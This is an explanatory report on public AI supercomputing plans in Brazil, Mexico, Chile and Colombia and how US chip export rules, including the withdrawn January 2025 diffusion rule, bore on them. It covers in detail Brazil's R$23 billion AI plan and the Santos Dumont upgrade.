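# Public AI compute plans in Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia under US chip export rules

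## Latin America's public supercomputers and US chip controls before 2025

Since 2024 the governments of Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia have drawn up plans for publicly owned computers that can train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The chips that perform most of the computation in these machines come mainly from American designers, chiefly Nvidia, and the United States controls exports of these chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that capped the number of advanced chips most countries, including these four, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

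How much that episode mattered to the four governments depends partly on which computers they had in 2024 and what US law already allowed them to buy.

### Accelerators and numerical precision

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. An ordinary processor runs a few long sequences of instructions quickly, whereas a GPU applies the same simple operation, usually multiplying and adding, to thousands of numbers at once. Training a neural network consists largely of this arithmetic.

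A single accelerator has far too little memory to train a large model and would take too long. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than four H100s can hold. Training the model takes several times more memory than storing it. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, small by the standards of today's leading laboratories, would take one H100 about 32 years at its full 16-bit speed. A thousand H100s would finish in about 12 days if they never had to wait for one another.

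In practice the chips do wait, because they must keep exchanging results during training, so the connections between them matter almost as much as the chips themselves. NVIDIA gives a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, compared with 128 for the standard connection inside a server. It sells a separate network, InfiniBand, to join servers. If a government buys a thousand GPUs and spreads them over a hundred university laboratories, they will be useful, but not as a machine for training large models.

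Engineers state the speed of such machines in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the figure means little without the numerical precision, that is, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulation usually needs 64 bits, since small rounding errors can pile up over a long calculation. Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers, so developers work at 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data traffic, and the same chip gets through many more of them. The H100 illustrates the difference:

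| Bits per number | Speed in teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) | Speed with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | – |
| 16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The higher 16-bit and 8-bit figures in the last column come from NVIDIA's product page. They assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. The 64-bit figure depends on special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Without them, the H100 reaches 34 teraflops.

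A ministry that installed a thousand H100s could thus announce a computer of 67, 989 or nearly 4,000 petaflops, and each figure would be correct. Readers also need to know whether a figure is theoretical or measured. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists both the theoretical peak speed of the hardware and its measured speed on Linpack, a standard 64-bit test.

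### What the region had in 2024

Brazil's main public research supercomputer was Santos Dumont, which the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) runs in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. In early 2024 its capacity was 5.1 petaflops and it had more than 2,000 active users, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brazil improves its supercomputer infrastructure*. About 76 H100s would in theory match that speed at 64 bits. LNCC reserved the machine for academic research. According to LNCC, any researcher at a Brazilian teaching or research institution could apply for time by submitting a proposal that demonstrated its scientific merit. By the end of 2023 the machine had served 430 projects, including the sequencing of 19 coronavirus genomes within 48 hours in March 2020.

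Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer opened in 2015 at 1.1 petaflops. A consortium led by Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, supported its expansion to 5.1 petaflops in 2019, and Petrobras was paying for a further extension in 2024. Other public machines in Brazil were much smaller. The fastest at any Brazilian university, Coaraci at the University of Campinas, ran at 0.8 petaflops. Paulo José da Silva e Silva, who heads a public computing centre in São Paulo state with 737 users, told Pesquisa FAPESP that its equipment was fully occupied and had a long waiting list. Aerospace researchers at Campinas had been sending their work to supercomputers in the United States and France, which took six months on average.

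Pégaso, the largest computer in Latin America at the time, belonged to Petrobras, which bought it from the French firm Atos for R$300 million in 2022. TOP500 (2024) ranked it 70th in the world in November 2024, with 19.07 petaflops measured and 42.00 theoretical. Petrobras uses its production supercomputers to process seismic data and model oil reservoirs, so Pégaso was public only in the sense that the state controls Petrobras. A university group that wanted to train a language model could not count on access to it. According to BNamericas' *Spotlight*, nine of the ten Latin American machines in that ranking were in Brazil, and six of those nine belonged to Petrobras. Brazil's position in such rankings is due more to oil exploration than to public research.

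Mexico's most powerful supercomputer is usually said to run at 2.3 petaflops. José Merino, head of the country's Telecommunications and Digital Transformation Agency, gave that figure in November 2025, in remarks quoted in Fortune's *Mexico reveals ‘Coatlicue,’ Latin America’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). He did not name the machine, but the figure matches Yuca, at the University of Sonora. A promotional case study by AMD, the American company whose chips Yuca uses, lists a theoretical speed of 2.3 petaflops, a measured speed of 1.5 petaflops at 64 bits, about 536 users and only 12 GPUs. Yuca may not have been running in 2024. The university began the project in 2023, and its computing centre was still presenting Yuca as the new system in October 2025, in ACARUS (2025). If it started after 2024, Mexico's best public machine that year was slower than 2.3 petaflops.

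The public computers in Chile and Colombia were smaller still. Chile's national high-performance computing laboratory (NLHPC), at the University of Chile, serves scientists, state bodies and companies, according to CMM, the university's mathematical modelling centre. The newer part of its machine had 12 AMD GPUs and ran at 260 teraflops. Even in 2026, NLHPC's *Hardware Disponible* listed a total of 479 teraflops. Colombia's government had a 17-billion-peso computer that its technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, said was "not doing anything". The government proposed to spend another 1.5 billion pesos (about $330,000) to raise the machine from 17 teraflops to 130, which would have made it the most powerful in the country, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Colombia turns underused data center into supercomputer*. The upgraded machine was meant for government, universities and businesses.

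Argentina is outside the four countries but belongs in the comparison because its weather service had Clementina XXI, measured at 5.39 petaflops. RedCLARA's *New report on HPC in Latin America and the Caribbean* therefore ranks Argentina second in the region by installed capacity, behind Brazil and ahead of Mexico, Chile and Colombia.

Operators had bought these supercomputers mainly for simulation, and none was the kind of AI machine described in the later plans. The public ones in Mexico and Chile had only dozens of GPUs, while a large AI training run needs thousands.

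### How the United States controlled chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its Commerce Control List gives every listed item a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. An exporter looks up the item's code, then checks why BIS controls the item and whether those reasons apply to the destination country. If they do, the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for an exception. BIS also announces in advance whether it will probably approve licence applications (a "presumption of approval") or deny them (a "presumption of denial").

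BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A consists largely of members of international agreements on arms and sensitive technology, Group B is a long list of countries eligible for certain exceptions, and Group D contains countries that concern the US government for reasons such as national security, missile technology or a US arms embargo. A country can belong to several groups, and BIS sometimes moves countries between them. In December 2020 it put Mexico in more permissive groups, citing the country's membership of international agreements on arms and sensitive technology, according to Global Compliance News' *US BIS Amends Country Groups for Ukraine, Mexico and Cyprus* (2021).

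US export rules still apply after a chip leaves the country. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need its own licence. A Brazilian laboratory would need BIS's permission to sell its H100s to a firm in China. The rules also cover some chips made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100.

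The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation. The licence requirement covered exports to China and Macau. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to the countries in Group D listed for national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, except those also in the most trusted parts of Group A. Exports to the embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. For most other countries on the list, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, exporters needed a licence but could generally expect to get one. The rule also replaced the earlier measure of a chip's power with Total Processing Performance, a score based on speed and precision. The H100 scores more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

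None of these controls applied to Brazil, Mexico, Chile or Colombia. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's table of country groups, listed all four in Group B as of 1 November 2024, and Brazil and Mexico also in parts of Group A. None was in Group D, where the only Latin American and Caribbean countries were Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela. The special provision for foreign-made AI chips had the same geographical limits, so it did not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to São Paulo. According to the law firm Covington, the worldwide licence requirement for these chips and the extension of the foreign-made chip provision to every destination were both new in January 2025.

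Until then, a government or university in any of the four countries could buy H100-class chips without a licence under the AI chip rules. LNCC did so for the new part of Santos Dumont, which was already in the TOP500 list of November 2024 and runs on Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which are from the same generation as the H100.

The 2023 rule applied based on the buyer's ownership as well as its location, so a data centre in Chile needed a licence if its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. A particular sale could also fall under older BIS controls, which covered powerful computers sold as complete systems, as well as military uses and blacklisted buyers anywhere in the world. But the AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023 did not prevent an ordinary public research centre from getting a larger machine.

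### Sovereign compute

Officials often justify public AI computers in terms of sovereignty. Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state owns or controls on its own territory. The term covers at least three things, and a country can easily have one without the others.

A government that owns a supercomputer has the right to decide who uses it and for what. A government that rents capacity in an American cloud company's São Paulo data centre has its computing done in Brazil, but the company still owns the machines, and the government's access ends with the contract.

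Whoever holds the administrator passwords, allocates computing time, installs updates and can switch the system off controls its operation. A ministry may own every server and still leave all of this to a contractor. If the contractor is American, US law can oblige it to hand over data that it stores abroad. Technology companies now sell packages meant to address these concerns. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, and concludes that the packages offer more domestic control over infrastructure and data but often only change how customers depend on foreign suppliers.

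Control of chip supply means being able to obtain new accelerators and spare parts without another government's consent. None of the four countries had this control in 2024, and no budget they were likely to approve would have bought it. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities treat it as a separate test, asking how much AI computing a country has on its territory, who owns the data centres by nationality, and where the chip vendors are from. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that a state may pursue sovereignty in some layers of the technology while relying on foreigners for others.

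Pégaso, for example, combined Brazilian ownership with dependence on US chips. A company controlled by the Brazilian state owned the supercomputer and used it for its own work. The Brazilian manufacturer Positivo assembled the servers, and the overall design was French. The processors came from AMD and the GPUs from Nvidia, both of which are under US jurisdiction.

The University of Sonora built its Yuca supercomputer under a project whose title referred to infrastructure for "data sovereignty". It chose AMD because, according to the head of its computing centre, AMD was cheaper and delivered faster, and because an existing GPU supplier could not meet demand. Staff then taught researchers to run programs written for Nvidia's chips on AMD's. This made the university less dependent on Nvidia, but AMD is also an American company, and any new US rule on AI chips would apply to both.

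## Brazil's 2024 AI plan and the Santos Dumont upgrade

On 7 March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked Brazil's National Council for Science and Technology (CCT), which brings together ministers, researchers and business representatives, for a national AI plan. According to Jornal da Chapada's *Lula lança Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he wanted a plan that the government could carry out and that was "genuinamente guarani", or home-grown. The council produced the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which proposed R$23 billion of spending from 2024 to 2028 and a public supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world.

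Later that March, LNCC agreed with a French supplier to enlarge its supercomputer, Santos Dumont. This much smaller project finished first, and officials then presented it as part of the plan.

### From request to final text

The drafting took four months. Council members sent in 38 documents with more than 300 proposals, and 300 people took part in six workshops, according to CCT's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the council's 29 July slides on the proposal. The next day, the government presented the proposal to Lula at a national science conference. He asked why Brazil should wait for AI from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan, and asked, "why not have our own?" At the exchange rate in Benedito's Reuters report on the event, *Brazil proposes $4 billion AI investment plan*, the R$23 billion came to $4.07 billion.

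The plan remained a proposal for almost a year before the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) published the final version, which IIA-LNCC, LNCC's AI institute, announced on 16 June 2025 in *Final Version* (2025). The total and the 54 long-term actions were the same as in 2024. The 2024 slides give nearly every action a target, a budget and a funding source, but MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the official English edition of the final text, includes only a description of each action, the problem it addresses and its expected effects. Checking the government's progress against its own deadlines therefore requires the 2024 proposal.

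The totals are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. The 2024 slides list 31 short-term projects worth R$435.04 million. The final text drops four of these, all at the state bank Caixa, including one costing R$40 million a year, but gives the same total for the remaining 27.

### Where the R$23 billion comes from

The plan divides the money among five areas and a set of short-term projects:

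| Area | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI in business | 13.79 | 59.9% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25.2% |
| Public services | 1.76 | 7.6% |
| Education and training | 1.15 | 5.0% |
| Short-term projects | 0.44 | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

Most of the money is therefore for companies. One action, financing AI projects in industry, accounts for R$9.1 billion, or almost 40% of the plan. This money is credit, partly from an industrial lending programme that already existed, and none of it is for public computers.

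The breakdown by source, also from the CCT slides, shows how little of the total is new public spending:

| Source | R$ billion |
|---|---|
| Credit, mainly from the development bank BNDES and the innovation agency Finep | 12.72 |
| Grants from the national science fund (FNDCT) | 5.57 |
| Federal budget, apart from those grants | 2.90 |
| Private companies | 1.06 |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 |
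| Other | 0.36 |

Companies have to repay the R$12.72 billion of credit. The FNDCT grants are real public spending, but the fund is old and also pays for other science. Hugo Valadares, a director at the science ministry, wrote in his August 2025 slides for Congress, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, that the government had that year placed some of the plan's actions in existing FNDCT programmes and created a new programme, IA Brasil, for others. The R$2.90 billion from the federal budget comes closest to new money, but the council called it a projection that depended on each year's budget. Grants and budget money together make up about 37% of the plan.

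Some of the spending started before the plan existed. Finep was already supporting ten of the 27 short-term projects in the final text. The largest of the ten, a R$92.5 million loan for corporate chatbots, accounts for about a fifth of the short-term budget.

### The supercomputer, the cloud, energy and chips

The largest item in the infrastructure area is R$1.8 billion for an AI supercomputer, about $318 million at the July 2024 exchange rate. Under the 2024 proposal, LNCC would upgrade Santos Dumont to rank among the five most powerful machines in the TOP500 within five years. Funding would come from FNDCT grants, Petrobras and São Paulo's state research foundation. By April 2025, a Brazilian government table listed FNDCT grants as the source of the entire R$1.8 billion.

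The final text calls for buying a "specialized supercomputer – Top 5 Worldwide". It does not mention Santos Dumont, set a deadline or specify which ranking "Top 5" refers to. The choice of ranking matters because the TOP500 tests 64-bit arithmetic, so a machine could be among the world's fastest for AI and still rank well below fifth on that list.

Smaller sums go to five regional computing centres (R$125 million), fast connections between supercomputers (R$52.4 million) and AI equipment at research institutions (R$250 million). Another R$1.1 billion is for Brazilian data and language models in Portuguese. The 2024 plan called for a robust Portuguese model within 12 months, four years before the deadline for the supercomputer, so its developers would have had to train it on Brazil's existing machines or rented ones.

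The state-run cloud belongs to the plan's public services area. Two government IT companies, Serpro and Dataprev, were to put R$1 billion into data centres that only public bodies or state companies would manage, and agencies were to move their classified data there by 2027. The state would also hold the encryption keys, according to *Soberana AI* (Lambauer, 2025), a commentary from the Brazilian law firm KLA. This would give the government control over how the system operates, but the plan sets no condition on where the hardware comes from.

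For energy, the plan offers R$500 million to 42 projects for renewable power, better cooling and more efficient equipment, mainly at public research institutions. A separate R$2.3 billion of credit is for data centres that run on renewable energy, with priority for the North and Northeast. The ministry treats electricity as one of Brazil's main advantages, since renewable sources supplied 89.2% of it in 2023.

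The chip provisions are the most ambitious relative to their budget. With R$765 million, Brazil was to form at least two international partnerships within 12 months, develop AI accelerators within 24 and complete two full racks of computers within 36. The ministry wants to "reduce or eliminate" dependence on foreign suppliers of critical AI components. But the plan aims to train only 50 AI chip designers by 2028, about two years after the accelerators were due. In the April 2025 table, FNDCT grants cover R$125 million of the R$765 million, leaving most of the cost to loans, companies and international organisations.

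None of the 54 actions provides for a factory that could make such chips. A Brazilian design would still need a foreign manufacturer, and US rules can apply to chips made abroad with American technology. By August 2025 the government had signed agreements with Spain, Portugal and Chile on AI hardware or shared infrastructure, and was negotiating with China and India, according to Valadares.

### Sovereignty and export controls

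The ministry says it wants national AI because models trained on Brazilian data would better handle Portuguese and the country's cultural diversity. It says national AI would also let the state keep control of sensitive information, make Brazilian companies more competitive and keep more skilled people in the country. In her foreword, the science minister, Luciana Santos, adds that Brazil should develop its own solutions and not simply import them.

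The plan's final text mentions foreign restrictions once, in a passage on control over data and critical technologies, where MCTI recommends "taking precautions against potential technological curtailment measures". The passage names no country, law or product. The phrase could cover an export ban on chips, but also a foreign company cutting off a cloud service or a software licence. The final text never mentions US export controls. It refers to the United States mainly to compare numbers of data centres (over 5,000, against 168 in Brazil) and as an example of how to govern AI.

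The omission of the US rule is more telling because the final version came out five months after Washington announced its worldwide cap on chip imports and one month after it withdrew the cap. The ministry could have added the rule, since it had updated the text to include a cheap Chinese model released in 2025 in its timeline of AI history. The 2024 slides lack the warning about curtailment, but they are only a summary, so this does not prove that the ministry wrote the warning in response to Washington.

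The government set the top-five target and the R$1.8 billion in July 2024, six months before the US rule appeared, so the rule cannot have caused either. The drafters may have had the earlier US controls on China in mind, but nothing in the slides or the final text shows this.

### What LNCC installed

LNCC and Eviden, the supercomputing business of the French company Atos, signed their agreement on 27 March 2024 at a Brazil–France economic forum. The contract was worth US$19.4 million and was to add 17 petaflops, according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. Petrobras paid around R$100 million, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, about an eighteenth of what the AI plan later set aside for its supercomputer.

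This happened 20 days after Lula asked for a plan and four months before one existed. LNCC's notice lists simulation, data analysis and energy research, and does not mention AI. But when Eviden announced the finished upgrade on 9 July 2025, the headline of Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) called it the first step in the AI plan. A month later, Valadares listed it among the plan's deliveries. The hardware is useful for AI, but the PBIA did not start or fund the project.

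Eviden's full announcement, *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade*, describes five groups of equipment. A blade is a thin server that slides into a rack, and a node is one computer within the larger machine.

| Equipment | Main chips | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| 62 blades | 248 H100 GPUs, with Xeon processors | Nvidia, Intel |
| 36 blades | 144 Grace Hopper chips (processor and GPU combined) | Nvidia |
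| 18 nodes | 36 MI300A chips (processor and GPU combined) | AMD |
| 60 nodes | 120 EPYC processors | AMD |
| 4 nodes | Grace processors | Nvidia |

Santos Dumont thus gained 428 accelerators, 392 of them from Nvidia.

Before the upgrade, the usual figure for Santos Dumont's speed was 5.1 petaflops. Eviden gives 18.85 petaflops afterwards, almost four times as much. Eviden also describes this as about 575% more than the original 2015 machine, which cannot be right because that machine ran at 1.1 petaflops and the new figure is 17 times as high. TOP500 lists the new system at 14.29 petaflops measured and 20.26 theoretical. It listed the main 2019 extension at 1.85 petaflops measured.

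These figures are all for 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the 392 Nvidia GPUs have a combined theoretical speed of about 388 petaflops. Running at that speed without interruption, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month. A real run would take longer, partly because the GPUs have to wait for one another. The machine can train modest language models and adapt larger ones, but a team that needed all of it for months would leave little for its many other users.

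Petrobras's share of the machine's time is also unclear. After a Petrobras-led consortium paid for the 2019 expansion, the company and the consortium's technology partners could use the machine alongside Brazilian scientists, according to TB Petroleum's *Libra Consortium invested R$ 63 million to expand Santos Dumont's processing capacity*. The trade publication The Next Platform, in *Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions*, could not determine how much of the new capacity the company will get.

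### A French machine with American chips

Eviden designed the racks and blades, which it makes at its factory in France. It also supplied the liquid cooling, which captures 98.5% of the heat in the racks, and assembled the supercomputer. But the main processors and all the accelerators come from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the network connecting them is Nvidia's InfiniBand.

Buying from a French company therefore gave Brazil a partner outside the United States for design and assembly, but not another source of accelerators. US rules also cover re-exports, so they still apply to an H100 sold through France. This made no practical difference to Brazil in 2024, because it needed no licence. If the United States had introduced a licence requirement, Eviden would have faced the same restriction as an American seller.

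Having both Nvidia and AMD hardware gives LNCC some protection if either company runs short of chips or raises its prices, because its staff and users already have experience with both. It doesn't protect LNCC against US export rules. The Next Platform saw the upgrade partly as a hedge between the two suppliers and a test for a much larger purchase.

### How far from the top five

Japan's Fugaku, the fourth-fastest machine in the TOP500 in November 2023, ran at 442 petaflops, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. The upgraded Santos Dumont reached about 3% of that speed. It entered the list at 89th in November 2024, then fell to 107th in June 2025, 122nd that November and 141st in June 2026 as faster machines came into service elsewhere.

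Something similar had probably happened earlier, when newer machines pushed Santos Dumont off the TOP500 list by November 2023. Pesquisa FAPESP attributed its absence to its mixture of different hardware, but TOP500 had ranked the 2019 extension 462nd out of 500 in November 2022.

The budget was also too small for the target. The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that a 400-petaflop machine might cost about $408 million. At that price, the plan's R$1.8 billion would buy a little over 300 petaflops, too few to overtake Fugaku even on the 2023 list. Chips deliver more performance for the same money each year, but that would help other buyers as well as Brazil. With a larger budget, Brazil could conceivably have built a top-five machine, but it would probably not have stayed in the top five for long.

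Valadares told Congress that Santos Dumont was the fastest supercomputer in Latin America. That is true only among non-industrial machines, since Petrobras's Pégaso was faster. LNCC more carefully calls Santos Dumont the most powerful in the region for academic research.

The government changed the target in 2026, when it decided to buy two supercomputers in the world's top ten, one American and one Chinese, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. That August, it announced the purchase of a supercomputer for about R$1 billion (Lusa, 2026).

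### Doubts about money, staff and electricity

The Next Platform found no sign in 2025 that anyone had ordered a top-five machine. Lambauer doubted that the government could coordinate so many ministries for so long, since Brazil has often struggled to sustain long-term programmes. In October 2025 the Senate's science committee held a hearing on the plan under Marcos Pontes, an opposition senator and former science minister (Senado Federal, 2025). That December the Senate set out to evaluate, among other things, whether the government could carry out the plan.

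The ministry responded with a count of the plan's actions. By August 2025 it had delivered or begun 31% of them and meant to launch another 48% before the end of the year, according to Valadares. Some results were ahead of target, with the government supporting seven national AI research institutes instead of the planned four. But the count gives a small grant programme the same weight as a R$1.8 billion computer. Under the supercomputer action, the ministry reported only the Santos Dumont upgrade, which Petrobras had paid for, and gave no date for the larger purchase. Payments were fastest in business credit, where Finep had disbursed R$5.7 billion to 787 projects.

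Staff may be harder to obtain than hardware. The ministry cites an estimate that Brazil would be short of 530,000 technology professionals between 2021 and 2025, and it acknowledges that many of the best leave the country. Lambauer expects foreign employers to keep attracting them. The plan budgets R$1.15 billion for education and training, plus R$600 million for salary supplements and research projects meant to keep 1,000 AI specialists in Brazil. In August 2025 the new AI scholarships had not yet launched.

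In the plan's final text, the ministry warns that new supercomputers and data centres could overload the national grid, and calls for careful planning and large investments in efficiency. Before its upgrade, Santos Dumont needed about 1,500 kilovolt-amperes to run and keep cool, which is at most 1.5 megawatts. Several of the world's fastest supercomputers use more than 10 megawatts. Brazil's large share of renewable power would keep the emissions of such a machine low, but the site would still need a grid connection that can carry the load. The R$500 million energy programme also had not started by August 2025, because the ministry was waiting for approval of the science fund's investment plan for the year.

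## The January 2025 US rule and the limits it set for Latin America

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It required a licence for every destination in the world, with exceptions that depended on who was buying, where and how much. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but BIS withdrew the rule that month and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

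### Which chips needed a licence

The requirement covered chips above a certain Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score BIS introduced in 2023. An exporter calculates TPP by multiplying the chip's theoretical speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and uses the highest result at any precision. The calculation excludes any speed gained from sparsity.

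The H100 performs 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to figures compiled by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Multiplying that by 8 gives a score of 15,831 TPP. The score is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast but each operation uses twice as many bits. At 64 bits it would be about 4,300. Dividing any of the rule's limits by 15,831 converts it into H100-equivalents.

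Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they had enough performance for their area. Exporters could ship weaker data-centre chips to Latin America without a licence. A separate exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. The licence requirement also applied to chips made in Taiwan or sold through a French company.

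### The three groups of countries

BIS exempted 18 allies from most of the new requirements. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could generally keep buying chips without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass them on to a company from outside the group. The exemption depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Brazilian company could not have used it by opening a data centre in Spain.

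BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them, including China, Russia, Cuba and Venezuela.

All other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia, fell into the middle group, which commentators called Tier 2. BIS did not list the countries in this group. Canada was exempt, unlike Mexico, the other neighbour of the United States.

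### The reasons BIS gave

BIS argued that advanced AI models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Training such models takes large clusters of chips, so the agency wanted those clusters built where theft and diversion were less likely. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

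BIS also wanted to preserve the US lead in AI. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the rule, called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The fact sheet also presented the rule as streamlining licensing. That was partly true for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which already needed licences and would now have an exception for small orders, but for Brazil and Mexico the licence requirement was new.

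BIS gave two criteria for the exempted allies: their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and their business environment would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. In a later passage on AI models, BIS described the second criterion as AI use with significant economic benefits. It published no assessment of individual countries against either version.

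BIS gave no reason specific to Latin America. A reader can infer that BIS thought Brazil and Mexico failed at least one criterion, but not which one. BIS also did not explain why Mexico did not qualify, even though it had moved Mexico into more permissive country groups in 2020.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. This commentator's interpretation could explain Brazil's exclusion, but it does not easily explain why NATO members such as Poland and Portugal were also left out.

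BIS said the limits on the middle group would reduce diversion and encourage data-centre owners to accept US security conditions in return for more chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Barath Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that governs where countries deploy chips and how they secure them, as well as how many they import.

### The routes open to a buyer

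Buyers in all four countries had several ways to get chips. The limits below come from the rule, and the third column divides each one by the H100's score.

| Route | Limit | H100-equivalents | Uses up the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
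| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | up to 1,580 million TPP per country | about 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000 to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user, such as a US cloud company | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one such country | depends on the company | No |
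| Manufacturers | none | none | No |

The exception for small orders would have covered any public computer the four countries had in 2024. The 392 Nvidia GPUs in the upgraded Santos Dumont total about 6.2 million TPP, less than a quarter of one year's allowance. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand.

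A buyer with the full allowance of 1,700 H100s could have completed a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week if the chips ran at their maximum 16-bit speed. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which BIS began to control AI models themselves, would have taken nearly two years at that speed.

Public buyers could have had trouble using the exception, because the exporter had to ship directly to the owner and it did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country. A Brazilian firm that imported GPUs, built them into servers and sold the servers to a university could not have used it.

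The rule was also unclear about who counted as one buyer. Its introduction defines the buyer as the entity that owns the chips, but the regulation itself refers to the "ultimate parent entity". The rule has no guidance on how to apply this definition to a government. If BIS had treated the Brazilian federal government as the parent of its laboratories and universities, they might all have had to share a single allowance of 1,700 H100s a year.

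**Licences under the national cap.** For larger orders, exporters could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP and follow a policy of denial after that. Under the regulation, the cap was cumulative for the three years from 2025 to 2027, although one sentence in the introduction describes BIS counting licences "in a given calendar year". Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country freed up room under the cap.

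Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so Brazil, with more than 200 million people, had the same limit as Uruguay, with about 3.5 million. BIS said it had based the separate limits for validated companies on the size of the clusters needed to train leading models, but it gave no comparable calculation for the 790 million country cap.

Buyers within a country would have competed for chips under the same cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives an example in which chips licensed to a company without validated status count against the cap of the country that hosts its data centre. One very large private project could therefore have used up Brazil's cap before the government bought anything.

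Public procurement would have made this worse. Each application needed a purchase order or equivalent contract, though the contract could be conditional on the licence, so a ministry would have had to run its tender and choose a supplier before the supplier could apply. The licence would generally have been valid for one year instead of the usual four, so a project with long delays might have needed an extension. BIS planned to publish how much of each country's allocation it had licensed, which would at least have let a ministry see the risk.

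According to BIS, the cap would let countries develop any AI model except the most advanced, but it seems to have been somewhat looser than that. A country that put 50,000 H100s into one machine could in theory have completed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 23 days at full 16-bit speed. A real run would take longer, perhaps two months. None of the four governments was planning a machine of that size.

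BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, which an exporter seeking to exceed the ordinary cap could prompt by naming the relevant foreign officials in its application. When BIS published the rule, it left the list of countries with a higher cap blank. The list was still blank in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

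A data-centre owner could also apply to become a national validated end user in one country. This gave it its own allocation, starting at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025 and reaching about 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Several companies in the same country could each have the full amount. BIS chose these numbers to keep each company about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

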